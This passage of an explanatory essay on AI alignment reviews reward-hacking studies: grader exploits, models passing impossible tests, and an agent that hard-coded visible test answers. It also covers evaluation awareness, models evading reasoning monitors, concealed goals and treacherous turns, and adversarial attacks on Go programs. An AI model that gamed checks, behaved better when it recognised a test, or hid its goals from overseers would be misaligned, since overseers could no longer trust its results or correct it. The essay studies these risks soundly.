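The size of the model that wrote the answers made little difference. The researchers compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against the same imitation. True quality peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the imitation overstated quality by almost the same amount. The larger model gained less from optimization because it started out better. The damage came from the amount of selection, and it did not start sooner in the more capable model.

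Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports one for training methods without a separate reward model. In that study, smaller models exploited simple features, such as the length of an answer, more than larger models did. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of human preference data to the law. They used a judge with 70 billion parameters and imitations of it with 0.6 to 4 billion, and their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in quality.

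*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medical questions with a weak grader that checked answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the weak grader gave credit for more and more criteria that a panel of reference graders rejected, and the share of such criteria grew at a similar rate in all three models. The larger models also gave better answers by the panel's standards. Over this range, there was no size threshold at which exploitation began, and it did not clearly increase with size.

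Smooth curves are evidence that weak systems can reveal something about stronger ones, at least when a flaw can be exploited gradually, like a grader's tendency to score long answers higher. They are less informative about an exploit that a system either finds or doesn't. In the programming experiment, an object that equals only some of the expected answers would earn little reward, so there may be no mild form of the exploit to measure.

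### Stronger models that cheat more, or less

From 2025 onward, researchers could study these questions in models that write and run code on their own. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI, describes its tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote one that found the correct answer in the grader's memory, returned it, and stopped the timer from measuring the real running time.

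o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task it hacked in every run. The difference might be because RE-Bench tasks are harder, but they also let the model read the whole scoring function, which makes exploits easier to find and may give the model the idea of hacking. METR had the impression that o3 hacked substantially more than earlier models, but had not measured this.

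*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave different models the same programming problems, with tests changed to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by breaking them. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 76% of the tasks in one set based on real software projects and 54% in another. More capable models generally cheated more, except in Anthropic's Claude family, where the newer and more capable Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

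Passing an impossible test takes some skill, so this measure partly reflects ability. A weak model that tried to cheat and failed would count as honest. The rates also depended heavily on the problem set and the instructions. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of tasks in one set of short, self-contained problems. In another such set, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when the instructions were loose. With a few sentences of instructions to stop and report faulty tests, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. GPT-5's drop was larger than most gaps between models.

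Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts, such as reading a leftover file that contained the answers. Each task had a standard version and a harder one with the same shortcuts but more data, tighter limits and stricter checks. Five of the models are listed below.

| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Exploits, standard version | Exploits, harder version |
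|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 were about equally good at the tasks, but only o3 used exploits on the standard version. Across all 13 models, the correlation between completing tasks and exploiting them is about 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. Training explains more than capability does. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero mainly with reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero's exploit rate was more than 20 times as high. Thaman notes that Palisade Research reported similar behavior in 2025 when it had two reasoning models, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, play chess.

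Every model used exploits more often on the harder versions. The increases for models that started near zero are too small to be reliable individually, but the pattern across all 13 models is reliable. An honest solution took a median of 12 actions on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones, while the exploits were equally easy on both. In chains of linked tasks, exploits became much more common at the fifth step, the first whose result a model could not check itself. This is a threshold in how difficult the work is for the model. It implies that a model's clean record on easy tasks is weak evidence of how the same model will behave on hard ones.

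Greater capability therefore makes exploits easier to find, but it also lets the model solve more tasks honestly. Which effect is larger depends on the difficulty of the tasks people then give the stronger model.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) show the second effect in *SpecBench*. They asked coding agents to build 30 complete programs, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but other tests that combined the features were hidden. Almost every agent did nearly perfectly on the visible tests. More capable models had a smaller gap between their scores on the visible and hidden tests, but even the best model had one.

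Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but most of it came from programs whose parts did not work together, and deliberate exploits were rare. The gap therefore overstates exploitation by weak models, which are worse at engineering. The worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of lines of code in the researchers' own version of the program. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

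One of the rare exploits almost exactly fits the policy-set formula for wider options. An agent asked to write a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, first wrote a genuine one of 7,900 lines. It passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, the agent wrote a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and printed stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The genuine compiler was still available, but the search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

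The newest results suggest a decline in obvious cheating. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tentative tests that put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in situations designed to tempt it. The model cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Opus 5.5.

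But on one task, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, and in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment measured agents' behavior. The same sentence barely changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 sometimes misreported what its code did, and that it exploited a weakness in a coding task that was not designed as a trap. So part of the decline may occur only in situations that the model recognizes as tests.

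These declines refute the simple prediction that stronger systems always exploit flaws in their goals more, but not the threshold claim, which concerns options that no current system can reach. Developers can also train against the exploits they know about, which would lower the rate on familiar tests without affecting the rate on unfamiliar ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, warns against inferring any general effect of scale from such comparisons, because the models differ in training, design and instructions as well as size.

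### What happens after a ban or a patch

If the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument is right, an optimizer will replace a banned exploit with a similar one. Beigi and colleagues tested something close to this. When 40% of their model's programs were hacks, they made copies of the model and continued training each copy with two of the three loopholes closed, without telling it about the change. After 60 more steps, the copies used the remaining loophole in 49% to 61% of their programs, depending on which loophole was left open. Hacking was already rising, so the patches may not have increased it, but they clearly shifted it to the open loophole.

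The researchers trained another copy of the model on the complete tests, which reward only working programs. Hacking dropped to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. When they switched back to the flawed tests after 80 steps, frequent hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Training on the complete tests had reduced hacking without removing the model's knowledge of the exploits. Throughout that training, the model remained just as good at explaining, when asked, how a given program could fool the tests.

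Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations that had once contained loopholes. A language model proposed plans and earned reward for good outcomes under the rules, without being asked to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, the researchers' software added a written rule against it, and any later plan that broke that rule earned nothing.

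In the real-world cases, the model found 61% of the loopholes that regulators later closed. When the researchers extended five of the simulations from 10 rounds to 100, it kept finding more. Some later plans, including those in the drug patent simulation, used the same basic trick as earlier ones but described it in language that fit the new rules. Making penalties up to 20 times as large delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found.

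This is the closest experimental match to the story of the AI that keeps finding new ways to give people drugs, but it has limits. The plans were only text, and another language model decided what would happen if someone followed them. The reward gave extra credit for beating the previous best score, which pushed the model to keep searching. Some of its success may also have come from memory, because these historical loopholes are public record. The same model found 54% of them without further training when the researchers sampled many plans. In invented worlds, sampling found 61% of the planted loopholes and the trained model found 52%. Liu and colleagues also saw no effect of size in one pair of related models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, which each found about 52% of the historical loopholes.

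Other patches worked well. Thaman protected the grading files, limited what models could read and checked each step, which cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without significantly affecting honest success. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models in one early training run copied leaked answers in 12% of all attempts and 43% of rewarded attempts, until the developers removed the leaks they had identified. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a model that hacked in about half of its answers, even when instructed not to. Adding a term to the training objective lowered this to almost zero under all four sets of instructions tested.

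*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using an AI agent to look for exploits in a language model's training tasks. The agent found many that the developers had missed. They fixed these and ran the agent again, repeating the process until it found no more. This is good evidence that the tasks were safe against searchers as strong as that agent, but a stronger one might still find exploits.

Patches seem to work best when the list of exploits is short and the designers control the whole environment, as they do with a set of test files. Even there, a partial fix may only change how a model cheats. When Zhong and colleagues stopped models from editing the tests, Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied on that method, cheated much less. But models could still write code that recognized particular tests, or redefine what it meant for two values to be equal. In a system of laws or a market, nobody can list all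 the exploits, and the substitutes that Liu and colleagues observed are harder to rule out.

Punishing the behavior also risks making it harder to detect. METR cites OpenAI research in which this sometimes happened with models trained not to exploit a task. METR therefore suggests using a monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring function, without penalizing the model for getting caught.

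### Strong searchers and limited harm

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are not weak optimizers in mathematics or coding. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Some months earlier, Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision and that passed a standard set of more than 900 test programs.

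If edge-case failures appear when search gets strong, they should appear first in fields where search is already strong, such as coding, and researchers do find most of them there. But this pattern has another explanation. Developers train models on coding tasks with automatic scores, which reward exploiting the score and give models a lot of practice at it. Exploits are also easy to detect in these fields, because researchers can run a second set of tests. A lack of reports from other fields therefore does not show that models behave well there.

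The harm so far is mostly that people get software that does not do what they asked for. Zhong and colleagues quote a developer whose AI assistant deleted a file of failing tests without fixing the bug. METR judged the cheating it saw in 2025 to be relatively benign, since the models used obvious methods and described them openly. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans followed the user's intentions, o3 answered "no" all ten times. It still cheated in 14 of 20 runs where the prompt said the work would help scientists with real research, although METR thought the model could probably tell that the scenario was artificial.

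There is some evidence that exploiting tests is connected to behaving badly elsewhere. When Beigi and colleagues asked their models questions unrelated to programming, the better a model had become at recognizing exploits, the more often its answers were harmful or hostile to human interests. This relationship accounted for 77% of the variation between stages of training. Both measures rose during training, so one need not have caused the other, although skill at recognizing exploits rose about 45 steps earlier. The models also had no means of acting on their answers.

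These experiments show that a better searcher can abandon an honest solution for an exploit that a weaker one rarely finds, which is consistent with the threshold claim. But none of them gave a system the options that make the smile-maximizer dangerous, such as control over drugs, factories or people. The observed thresholds involved exploits within reach of existing models, and the weaker models often showed some sign of the problem. Experiments limited to such exploits can't settle whether weaker models will also show signs of later failures.

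## How much does good behaviour in today's systems tell us about stronger ones?

Engineers usually find out whether a machine is safe by trying it where a failure would do little harm. John Danaher, a legal scholar who discussed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a series of posts, called the AI version the safety test objection: developers can test an AI in a constrained environment and release it only if it behaves well there. If they test rigorously, the AI they release should pose no threat to human survival. Someone who makes this objection can accept that a disastrous AI is possible, because they claim only that there is a simple way to avoid releasing one.

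A close variant of this argument relies on the AI's weakness instead of a sealed environment. The idea is that any reasonably careful engineer will watch an AI while its abilities are limited and discard it if it misbehaves, so only well-behaved AIs will ever become strong. This could fail because the fastest project may not be a careful one, or because somebody may eventually lower the standard if no design passes the test. A confined AI can also affect the outside world by influencing the people who watch it. And an AI that modifies itself may come to differ from the one the engineers tested.

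Even if the developers are careful, the confinement holds and the design stays the same, it is unclear whether good behaviour from the weak system is a reason to expect good behaviour from the strong one.

### Two barrels

Somebody draws 100 balls at random from a large barrel, and all of them are white. If at least 3% of the balls were black, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so they can be fairly confident that black balls are rare in that barrel, but not in a second one. Skeptics about safety tests argue that a weak AI and its stronger successor are like two different barrels, because the stronger one chooses among options that the weaker one never considered.

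Good behaviour in weak AI systems can still be evidence about stronger ones if the two are similar, so skeptics need a specific reason to think that they differ. No physicist worries, for example, that measurements of the electron's mass made before January 1, 2017 might not apply after that date. For AI, skeptics cite three routes to a context disaster, in which a system that behaves well in one context causes harm in another: wider options, concealment and heavier computation. The disagreement is over how strong these reasons are. People who expect alignment to be difficult would say that if a well-behaved weak system became a harmful strong one, our surprise should be about 1 on a scale of 1 to 10.

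Machine learning has small examples of the problem. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the AI testing organization Apollo Research and from OpenAI, recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. As long as the coin stays there, running right and seeking the coin look the same, so a million successful runs would not reveal which one the agent had learned, but one level with the coin somewhere else would. In their other example, a program meant to detect pneumonia had learned to recognize which hospital took the X-ray.

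More tests of the same kind would not have exposed either flaw. The testers needed a situation in which the learned behavior would differ from the intended behavior. Such a situation is easy to set up once somebody suspects that the coin's position matters. With a much stronger AI, the situation that exposes a flaw may involve an option that no tester has thought of.

### What a clean record is worth

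The toy option space in which one option in a million is disastrous makes it possible to calculate how much a clean record should change somebody's mind. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that their proxy has this flaw and that it has no flaw at all. They run the weak system 100 times, each run samples n new options, and no disaster happens. Without the flaw, a clean record is certain. With the flaw, its probability is

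L = (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(100n).

If the flaw has a 50% chance of existing before any testing, and L is the probability of a clean record when it does exist, then by Bayes' theorem the probability that the flaw exists given a clean record is L/(1 + L). If the flaw exists, a strong system that samples a million options has a 63% chance of finding the disastrous one. Before any testing, a single run of the strong system therefore has a 31.6% chance of ending in disaster.

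| Weak system | Chance of 100 clean runs if the flaw exists | Probability of the flaw afterward | Chance of disaster in one strong run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples 100 options per run | 99% | 50% | 31.4% |
| Samples 10,000 options per run | 37% | 27% | 17% |
| Cannot reach the bad option | 100% | 50% | 31.6% |

A hundred clean runs of the weaker system provide almost no evidence that the flaw is absent. To lower their estimate of the flaw's probability to 1%, the engineers would need about 46,000 clean runs with 100 options per run, or about 460 with 10,000 options per run. A popular product reaches 46,000 runs quickly. But if the weaker system cannot reach the bad option at all, no number of clean runs would lower that estimate.

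In practice, engineers don't know whether the flaws in their system are within its reach. Imagine 100 designs, of which 50 are safe, 40 have flaws that a test would reveal, and 10 have flaws that it would not, either because the bad option is out of reach or because the AI conceals its goal. If the developers discard every design that fails, 60 remain, and 10 of those are dangerous. More testing of the same kind cannot lower that share. In general, if s is the initial probability that a design is safe and h is the initial probability of a hidden flaw, a clean record can raise confidence in its safety to at most

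s/(s + h),

which in this example is 83%.

Developers often retrain a model that fails a test instead of discarding it, as these engineers did. Suppose the engineers had retrained the 40 failures until all of them passed, and that half became safe while the other half stayed dangerous but stopped failing the test. All 100 designs would then pass, and 30 of them would be dangerous. There would be more safe designs than before, but passing would be weaker evidence of safety because the engineers had used the test to decide when to stop retraining.

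Bostrom answers the safety test objection by arguing that an unfriendly AI could conceal its goals. Behaving nicely under test is useful to both friendly and unfriendly AIs, so both would pass. A clean record is then equally likely either way and should not change anyone's mind about whether an AI is friendly. Danaher pointed out that, if we accept this, no amount of good behavior could rule out a later treacherous turn, and a hostile AI could already exist, waiting for its chance. His paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) compares Bostrom's position to the view that God may permit evil for reasons people cannot see.

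Bostrom's answer removes a reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that concealment is likely. If a test result is equally likely under two hypotheses, it doesn't change their probabilities, so anyone who had good grounds for thinking concealment improbable still has them. Other kinds of testing can provide some of those grounds. An AI can't conceal a goal unless it can model the people watching it and plan around them, so evidence that it lacks these abilities lowers h, even though its good behavior does not. Such evidence was easier to get for the systems of 2015 than for those of 2026.

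### The first critical try

Yudkowsky makes the pessimistic case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Yudkowsky argues that if a sufficiently capable AGI has the wrong goals, it will kill everybody. Its makers can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but they will have no chance to learn from that mistake and try again.

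Developers cannot train an AI on the cases that matter most. In ordinary training, they let a system act, score the result and adjust the system, which is impossible if the system's actions have killed its operators. They have to train the AI under safe conditions and hope that what it learns carries over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expects the change in conditions to be drastic, because greater intelligence gives the system new options in the world and probably new ways of thinking. Some problems may appear only then, and others may return after an early patch seemed to fix them.

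In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky tries to estimate how many alignment problems will appear late. One problem is that an AI may change its outward behavior to look better aligned than it is. For lack of better information, he supposes that this problem comes halfway through the order in which problems naturally appear, so about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear after AIs had begun to disguise themselves. Some may come later still. For example, an AI cannot have a realistic chance to kill and replace its programmers until it is already dangerous.

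Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot avoid the problem by building only weak systems, because somebody else will build a strong one. A sponge is perfectly safe, but making one does nothing to stop a less careful company. He thinks people could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, and he would accept a powerful AGI that had a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

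In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agrees that developers have to succeed on the first critical try, but disagrees that they cannot learn about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. He says researchers already had small models of alignment failures, unanswered theoretical questions, and standards for understanding the inside of a network that they could not yet meet. They could use all of these to tell whether they were making progress.

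He also rejects the idea of a sudden shift from safe conditions to dangerous ones. Developers train AI continuously as it gets more capable, and he sees nothing in the foreseeable methods that would require a single large jump. Against the worry that AIs will hide their abilities while they wait for an opportunity, he points out that training strongly favors systems that do impressive things, so an AI that has done something slightly less impressive will come before one that can design molecular machines. This is a good reason to expect advance notice of an AI's abilities but a weaker reason to expect advance notice of its goals, because an AI could do impressive work and still conceal what it wants.

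Christiano replies to the estimate about late problems by arguing that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, the problems it hides make no difference, because deception alone is enough for disaster. If they solve it, they can see those other problems and work on them. This reply is convincing for problems that exist in weaker systems but that deception would hide. It doesn't cover problems that appear only once the system becomes more capable, such as a bad option that only the stronger system can reach.

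The two men disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI will deliberately and permanently take control from humanity. He accepts that above some level of capability, AIs with very different motives would all do well in training, because that is how they keep their influence. He also expects that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so experience will not force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less.

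He compares training to animal breeding. He thinks people bred for friendliness and obedience would quite likely have those traits across the current range of human behavior. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the breeding program with care, he finds it plausible that it would break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities.

#### Whether progress comes in small steps

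Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, also expects gradual change. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he predicts that AGI will not arrive at a distinct moment, and that people may recognize it only in retrospect, as they do with recessions. AI systems are already far better at some things than at others, and industries will adopt them at different speeds. He assumes that future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of current ones. If so, lessons from today's models apply to stronger ones, and a safety method that shows no sign of working today probably won't work later either.

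The toy option space shows why the size of the steps matters. Suppose developers run 1,000 contained tests at each stage before moving to a system that samples ten times as many options.

| Options sampled per run | Chance of disaster in one run | Chance that 1,000 tests reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1% | Over 99.99% |

The developers will almost certainly discover the flaw by the third stage, while it still shows up in only one run in a hundred. If they had gone straight from 100 options to a million, they would have had a 10% chance of a warning, followed by a 63% chance of disaster in the first run. Gradual progress therefore makes a series of weak tests useful, but the developers still have to survive a failed test, notice what happened and correct the cause instead of the symptom. The calculation also applies only to a rare option.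 If the AI can't reach the bad option until the fourth stage, or hides its goal from the second stage onward, the first three stages look clean.

Barak uses the absence of a gap to argue against a popular plan, not to claim that safety will take care of itself. Under that plan, developers would first build an expert AI researcher, then have it solve alignment, and only then deploy powerful AI. Barak expects that by the time such a researcher exists, AI will already be in use throughout society, including in places where it could do great harm. Gradual change therefore makes today's tests more relevant, but it also removes the pause in which developers might have acted on the results.

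Barak's comparison with aviation illustrates how much evidence high reliability takes. Commercial flights have about one fatal accident in 16 million, and it took 50 years to reduce deaths per distance traveled by a factor of roughly 100. Showing such a low rate with 95% confidence from a clean record alone would take about 48 million consecutive flights without a fatal accident. That test covers only one well-defined outcome, while Barak notes that general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

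### Are obedient language models evidence?

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, argues that language models already provide some of the missing evidence. Around 2015, he says, many people expected it to be hard to build a general AI that follows human values. Models such as GPT-4 were general enough to count as a weak form of general AI, and they followed instructions. They could explain what an off-switch is and what would happen if it were used, but by default they did not try to stop anyone from using it. They did not pursue long-term goals unless people trained them to. Barnett concludes that people should now expect alignment to be somewhat easier than they had thought, although he doesn't consider it solved and accepts that it could become very difficult above some level of intelligence.

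Critics often answer Barnett that nobody doubted an AI would understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. He replies that his claim was always that the models do what people ask, not that they understand human values.

Bostrom's theory predicts that weak AI will behave well. In his story, self-driving cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they get smarter, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. A more general AI then passes careful tests in a sealed environment, with better results as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to turn on its makers. Barnett responds that the AI in this story is only pretending to be cooperative, and he sees no sign that models like GPT-4 were pretending.

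But Bostrom also describes a version without pretense, much like the smile example. In it, an AI sincerely tries to please its project's sponsor until it is intelligent enough to think of implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. GPT-4's sincerity would not prevent this. One of Barnett's critics thought it plausible that GPT-4's values might be slightly wrong in ways that would matter only if it became much more intelligent. Barnett called that view reasonable and said he could not rule it out, but he insisted that the evidence should still be given some weight.

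How much today's good behaviour should count depends on how likely pessimists would have thought it was. Suppose there was a 90% chance of seeing models as obedient as GPT-4 if alignment is easy. If the chance was also 90% if alignment is hard, their obedience is no evidence either way. If that second probability was 60%, someone who started at even odds should move to a 60% probability that alignment is easy, and if it was 30%, to 75%. Pessimists did not publish an estimate of this second probability in 2015, and it is easy to adjust one in hindsight. Bostrom's story suggests that his was fairly high. Anyone who expected general AI systems to resist shutdown as soon as they understood it must have had a lower estimate, and should move further towards thinking alignment is easy.

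Barnett's critic also objected that GPT-4 was barely an agent. It had broad knowledge of the world but was very bad at pursuing long-term goals, so it was not the kind of system the warnings were about. Barnett worried that people could use this defense indefinitely. He argued that if obedient AI turns out to be competitive with the dangerous kind, it hardly matters that the warnings were about the dangerous kind, because developers can build the obedient kind instead. He predicted that as models became more agentic over the next few years, with 10 to 1,000 times as much computing power, their willingness to accept correction would stay about the same.

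Since then, models have become far better at carrying out long tasks by themselves, so the critic's objection is now much weaker. The mixed record on cheating counts against the broad claim that models do what people want. But Barnett's prediction was about whether models will accept correction or shutdown, and the record on cheating is only indirect evidence about that.

A test that both sides accept may be hard to find. In an earlier exchange with Christiano on Arbital, Yudkowsky said he would be nervous about whether their disagreement could be tested before mistakes become critical. Barnett's critic likewise asked whether their predictions would differ before the point of no return, and suspected that they would not. If both views predict the same good behavior from every system that is safe to run, observing that behavior cannot settle the argument.

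### Models that recognize a test

All of these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars had software that recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. AI models can also detect signs that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This can distort the results even if a model has no secret plan, because its training may have rewarded better behavior in situations that look like tests.

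Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a flaw that makes it misbehave in 5% of ordinary situations. If a flawed model behaved the same way under test, it would have only a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 tests without a failure, so a clean record would reduce the probability of the flaw to about 0.6%. If it instead recognizes nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, it fails only 0.5% of tests and has a 61% chance of a clean record, so a clean record reduces the probability of the flaw only to 38%. If it recognizes every test and behaves well in all of them, the probability stays at 50%.

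Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests based on behavior. They study what they call metagaming, which includes reasoning about how somebody will grade or reward an answer. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less on one task when the prompt mentioned that the environment measured behavior, which suggests that the effect can be large.

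Even a failed test can be hard to interpret, because a model that realizes it is being tested may do worse as a result. OpenAI gives the example of a test in which the right response is to refuse dangerous instructions. A model may correctly recognize this as an alignment test but wrongly conclude that testers will reward it for following every instruction. It would then fail a test that it might have passed if it had taken the situation at face value. After long training to improve capabilities, some models reasoned about these matters so elaborately that the researchers could not easily tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment test or in training.

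OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it the world's most intelligent and aligned model. Apollo Research saw low rates of misbehavior in its tests of the model but higher rates of evaluation awareness. Transformer reports that Apollo concluded the low rates "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment." Apollo did not infer that the model was hiding bad goals. OpenAI acknowledged that it would probably be unable to tell if the model deliberately and covertly underperformed.

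Less than a week after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI expanded its account of the tests' limits. It now states that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. That absence is best considered together with the remaining failures, the findings on whether the model recognises when it is being tested, and the limits of monitoring. OpenAI and the skeptics now largely agree on the narrow question of what a clean record proves.

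OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its scores are therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same scores from GPT-6 Astra.

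These results partly support both Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky expected models to start adjusting their behavior for observers, making later problems harder to see, and something like an early form of this now interferes with tests. But it began in models that researchers can still examine safely, as Christiano said it could, and the researchers studying it supplied the examples.

Observing a model in ordinary use avoids part of the problem, because the model is doing real work, although it may treat the work as a test. Barak argues for more effort to detect harmful uses of AI, partly because monitoring a system in use can reveal new risks before they cause large-scale damage. Such evidence also accumulates much faster than laboratory results. However, it only shows how the system behaves with the options it already has, so a developer who is about to give it more options has to decide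 without evidence of how it will use them.

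## How can such failures be studied before a system is strong enough to show them?

Before developers give a system more options, they can look for indirect evidence of how it will use them. For example, they can study a narrow field, such as the board game Go, where search is already far beyond human ability and failures do no harm.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses these estimates to look ahead. The researchers trained an attacker program in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could see how KataGo's network responded to any position, but not the network's weights, and it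 could make only legal moves.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a rule against early passing, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games it played. They trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring.

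More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the new attacker still won most games. At 4,096 positions per move, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97% of games. At 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour, it won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

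This is close to Goodhart's curse. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances is a proxy U for the true result V, and the attacker searched for positions where U was far too high. The estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. Enthusiasts and professionals had practiced with KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had ever exploited this error. The result also counts against Hibbard's reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would not make such a crude mistake.

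An attack trained against an early version of KataGo did not work well on later versions, and the attack that beat the latest version did not work against the early one. Someone who had tested only the early version would have found a real weakness, but not the one that let the attack beat the latest version.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions, and the original attacker soon won almost no games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defense and two others by training new attackers against each.

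| Defense | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, up to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, up to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and KataGo | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table were variants of the ring attack, and a human player would find them about as easy to stop as the original. The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument predicts this pattern. Another attack, of a new kind, got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move, and training it took 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

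The defenses did make KataGo harder to beat. After the nine rounds, another new attacker won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined two types of network and cut an attacking program's success rate from 70% to 24%. Since defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program.

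This method needs a finished system to attack, an exact way to score the result, and a setting in which losing does no harm. In Go, both players choose from the same few hundred moves throughout, so the experiments provide no evidence about a system that gains new kinds of action. KataGo also lost because it misjudged how to reach the right goal, which is a different failure from the smile-maximizer's accurate pursuit of a wrong goal.

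### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

An attacker can show that a failure exists, but not how often ordinary use would produce it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate that frequency from near misses. A language model can answer the same query in different ways, so a query that has produced only refusals may still have a small chance of producing something harmful. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p. It measures how close a query comes to causing a failure, even if none occurs during testing.

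They convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

which is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S equal to 1/n then gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

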